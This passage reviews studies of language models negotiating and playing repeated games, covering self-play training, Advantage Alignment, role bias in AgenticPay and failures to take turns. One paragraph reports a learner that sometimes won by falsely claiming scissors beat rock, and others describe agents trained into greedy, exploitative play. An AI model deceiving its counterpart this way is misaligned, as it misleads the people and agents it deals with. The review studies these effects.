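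When two copies of a model played each other, training raised the average reward from 0.4 to 5.8 with λ = 0 and from 0.7 to 12.1 with λ = 1. In games with people, the reward rose from 0.8 to 4.9 with λ = 0 and from 4.6 to 11.6 with λ = 1. Nearly all of the improvement came from learning to finish a game. The two copies reached a valid agreement in only 6.8 percent of games before training, but afterward they did so in 96.4 percent with λ = 0 and 91 percent with λ = 1. Among games with people that ended in a deal, selfish models with more training scored no better than those with less. The strictly competitive model got better at agreeing with itself but still routinely failed to agree with people.

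The main results average the two players' scores, so they do not show whether one role did better.

The selection of records doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a deal gives one player 8 points and the other 3, when the average is 5.8. The model then learns from the player who got 8, and never sees the concession from the side of the player who made it. If the same role usually gets the 8, the training data will contain more examples of that role. But the few examples that survive from the other role all show it doing well, which could teach the model to hold out there too. The bias could go either way. (Comparing each record with the average for its own role, as SPIRAL's separate baselines do, would at least keep the number of examples closer to even.)

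### Both sides greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that self-play can make models less cooperative when each agent is trained on its own reward. They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the game's name and usual labels removed. Every model they tried at first earned more than it would have if both players always defected, but training moved them all towards defection.

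The same happened in Trust-and-Split, a game with conversation. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests. The players take turns speaking first, and each can expect to have the winning hand half the time.

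If the players always give all ten coins to whoever values them more, one gets 100 and the other 0, so over many rounds each averages 50. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, and each averages 27.5. Agents trained through self-play on their own rewards ended up averaging exactly 27.5. They learned to be honest about their hands and then ask for all the coins anyway. Training on the sum of the rewards raised the average to 49.9, but those agents were easy to exploit, earning 17.5 against the greedy agents' 50.6 when the two kinds played each other.

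Piche and colleagues looked for a method between these extremes and adapted one called Advantage Alignment. Let A₁(t) be player 1's advantage in round t (how much better than average it did) and A₂(t) player 2's. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) in player 1's update with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) S(t),

where S(t) is the sum of player 1's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more. The number γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the new term. Suppose a generous request by player 1 gives player 2 an advantage of 1. If player 1 has recently done well and S(t) is 2, the new term is 2βγ, and training makes the generous request more likely. If player 1 has done badly and S(t) is −2, the term is −2βγ, and training makes it less likely. The agent learns to be generous after good treatment and to withdraw its generosity after bad treatment. It needs the other player's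 rewards only during training.

Two such agents averaged 41.6 in Trust-and-Split. Against greedy agents they earned 26.2, close to what two greedy agents earn, while their opponents got 30. When Piche and colleagues froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a selfish learner against it, the learner ended up cooperating. But two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, so the method is not reliable. If those two runs earned about 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46.

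The main results don't give a separate payoff for each player. For the greedy agents, we can work the payoffs out from the rules: both ask for everything, so each gets half the coins and their payoffs are equally low. For the Advantage Alignment agents, the average is 41.6, but one player could still be giving way far more often than the other. Even if both give way equally often, Trust-and-Split is a weak test of fairness between roles. Its best outcome is also equal in the long run, so the players never have to choose between efficient outcomes that favour different sides, as a buyer and a seller do.

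### Lopsided deals without any training

Models also differ in which side they favour before anyone trains them to negotiate. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, tested five models on AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated purchases of goods, meals, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Each model played both the buyer and the seller in every purchase. The two sides had to agree on a price and other terms, such as the delivery time or the length of a lease. A better choice of these other terms can increase the total gain, while the price only divides that gain between the buyer and the seller.

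A side's score depends mainly on its share of the largest total gain available. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages and are also expressed as shares of that gain.

| Model in both roles | Buyer score | Seller score | Gap between the roles' averages | Average gap within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview** | 45.6 | 37.8 | 0.10, for buyers | 0.24 |
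| **GPT-5.4** | 34.9 | 32.8 | 0.03, for buyers | 0.17 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 30.7 | 34.6 | 0.05, for sellers | 0.18 |
| **Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct** | 23.1 | 30.8 | 0.10, for sellers | 0.18 |
| **InternVL3-38B** | 21.8 | 23.3 | 0.02, for sellers | 0.12 |

Gemini favoured buyers and Qwen favoured sellers by about the same amount. Both gaps are several times larger than the variation between repeated tests, but InternVL's gap is not. All five models faced the same tasks, so the rules alone cannot explain why different models favour different roles. A marketplace that switched from Qwen to Gemini could move money from its sellers to its buyers without anyone intending it.

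The last column shows a second kind of unfairness that doesn't appear in the averages. With Claude, the roles' average shares differed by only 0.05, but within a typical task one side got 0.18 more than the other. Claude must therefore have favoured the buyer in some deals and the seller in others, and these advantages even out only for people who make many deals.

Most deals also left 33 to 43 percent of the possible gain unused. Claude had the highest share of efficient deals, meaning those that used nearly all of the gain, at 21.2 percent. But only 8.5 percent of its deals were both efficient and reasonably even, with neither side getting less than about 28 percent of the gain. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.5 and 8.1 percent. About 60 percent of Claude's efficient deals were lopsided, compared with about 44 percent of GPT-5.4's. Finding the terms that create the most value seems to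 be a separate skill from dividing that value evenly.

### Equal quantities and unequal needs

A model that divides things equally may still not be treating the two sides fairly. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models share a stock of materials, such as wood and stone. Each model had private projects that required particular combinations of materials. After exchanging up to five messages each, both said what they would take. If their combined requests for any material exceeded the stock, neither earned anything.

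Suppose there are 6 units of wood and 6 of stone. One player's project needs 4 wood and 2 stone, and the other's needs 2 wood and 4 stone. Both can finish if each takes what it needs. If they split everything equally, each gets 3 wood and 3 stone, and neither can finish.

Yao and colleagues found that the players took equal quantities of a material in 12.5 percent of rounds, and that about half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. They call this perfunctory fairness and attribute it to saving effort, since players who agree on "half each" don't have to explain what they need. To test this, they ran games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini in which both players saw each other's projects in advance. Wasteful equal splits fell from 5 to 1.7 percent of rounds, which suggests that the models had been using equality as a substitute for that information.

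Knowing each other's needs didn't make the players good negotiators, though. They reached the best joint result about as often as before, and when a plan was merely adequate they were twice as likely to repeat it unchanged. They also seldom took turns at doing better. Across all the repeated games with fixed projects, the player who earned more changed from one round to the next only 16.3 percent of the time, and kept changing for four rounds in 2.2 percent of cases. (Some of those games had no conflict and gave the players no reason to alternate.)

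### Language models in Bach or Stravinsky

Earlier models also failed to take turns in repeated games of Bach or Stravinsky. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's preferred option. GPT-4 kept choosing that option. With payoffs of 3 and 2, a player who does this against an alternating partner averages 1.5 per round, but could average 2.5 by following the pattern. The partner also earns less than it would if they took turns.

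When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it was right from round 5 onward, but it did not use this knowledge when choosing its own move. When they asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round 6.

*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested how conversation affects the play of GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in a coordination game with payoffs of 10 and 7. In half the experiments, each player sent a message before every choice. Without messages, GPT-4o went from almost never meeting its partner to meeting it moderately often over ten rounds. With messages, it improved only slightly and coordinated less well overall. Llama 4 Maverick improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. The effect of messages on the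 players' rewards varied with the language of the game, and the results were noisy.

Buscemi and colleagues report only the sum of the two players' rewards, which shows how often the players met but not who gave way. Both models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would play.

### Speaking first and being called player 1

Before training, the sellers in Tabacof and Joglekar's experiment got worse deals than the buyers, even though the sellers always spoke first. This may be because only the seller's prompt included instructions to open conversationally and to name only the terms it mentioned. As the seller, the untrained 12-billion-parameter model named a term in its first message in 2.4 percent of negotiations, so the buyer usually made the first concrete proposal.

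After training at the tripled rate, the same model opened with terms in 76.6 percent of negotiations, and the 31-billion-parameter model did so in nearly all of them. The sellers would have scored about 0.75 if the buyer had accepted these opening offers, but they scored about 0.13 less in the final deals. Tabacof and Joglekar cite earlier findings that deals between language models follow the opening offer and that model buyers favour the first proposal they receive. Making the first offer may therefore matter more than speaking first. But the 4.5-billion-parameter model improved the most at that rate and opened with terms in only 20.7 percent of negotiations, so opening offers cannot be the whole explanation.

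Yao and colleagues also found that models tend to accept early proposals. When the other player told it what to take, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did exactly that 44 percent of the time, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32 percent and GPT-5 mini 21 percent. Most such proposals came in the first message, before either player had learned what the other needed. Yao and colleagues ran every set-up twice, swapping the first speaker, so that speaking order would not distort their averages, but they do not compare the earnings of first and second speakers.

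In AgenticPay, the buyer speaks first in every round, yet sellers scored higher with three of the five models, so speaking first gives no fixed advantage there. Here too, the two roles get different instructions. The prompt describes the buyer as looking for a good deal and the seller as trying to maximise profit "while being reasonable". A model that follows that wording closely would concede more as a seller, regardless of who speaks first.

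None of these experiments isolates the effect of the name "player 1". Buscemi and colleagues called their players agent1 and agent2 to keep the names neutral, but numbers may not be neutral for a language model. Flint Ashery and colleagues' populations came to favour one meaningless letter over another. To separate the effect of the name from the effect of speaking first, an experimenter could run every negotiation four times, once for each combination of the buyer's name (player 1 or player 2) and speaking order (first or second). If buyers earn more as player 1 whichever side speaks first, the name matters.

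### An experiment that varies only the roles

Comparing the training studies does not show that training one role makes a model exploit the other, or that training both makes it equal but greedy, because the studies differ in far more than the roles trained. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers faced partners that never learned, while the agents of Liao and colleagues and of Piche and colleagues played copies of themselves. The games, starting models and learning methods also differed.

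Piche and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained much the same learner, by much the same method, to play Trust-and-Split both in self-play and against a frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B. In self-play, both sides became greedy. Against the frozen model, the selfish learner's reward rose while its partner's fell, and it sometimes got its way by claiming that scissors beat rock. The comparison varies which model the partner is and whether it learns, but not which roles the learner practises, because both players in Trust-and-Split have the same role apart from the hand they draw.

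A controlled experiment could use Tabacof and Joglekar's contracts and a single starting model. One group of runs would train the model only as a seller, a second only as a buyer and a third in both roles, with the same frozen partners and rewards. If every run has the same number of games, a model in the third group gets half as much practice in each role, so a fourth group would train in both roles for twice as long. If the third and fourth groups have similar results that differ from those of the first two, the difference comes from the roles and not from the amount of practice. A fifth group could then replace the frozen partners with copies of the learner to show what self-play adds.

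Each group would need many seeds, since even Advantage Alignment gave opposite results in different runs. The experimenter would record the buyer's and the seller's scores separately before and after training, first with each model playing both sides and then with new partners, swapping the order of speaking and the players' names as above. The starting scores matter as much as the final ones because buyers began about 0.12 ahead with Tabacof and Joglekar's two larger models, and training that improved both roles equally would leave that gap unchanged.
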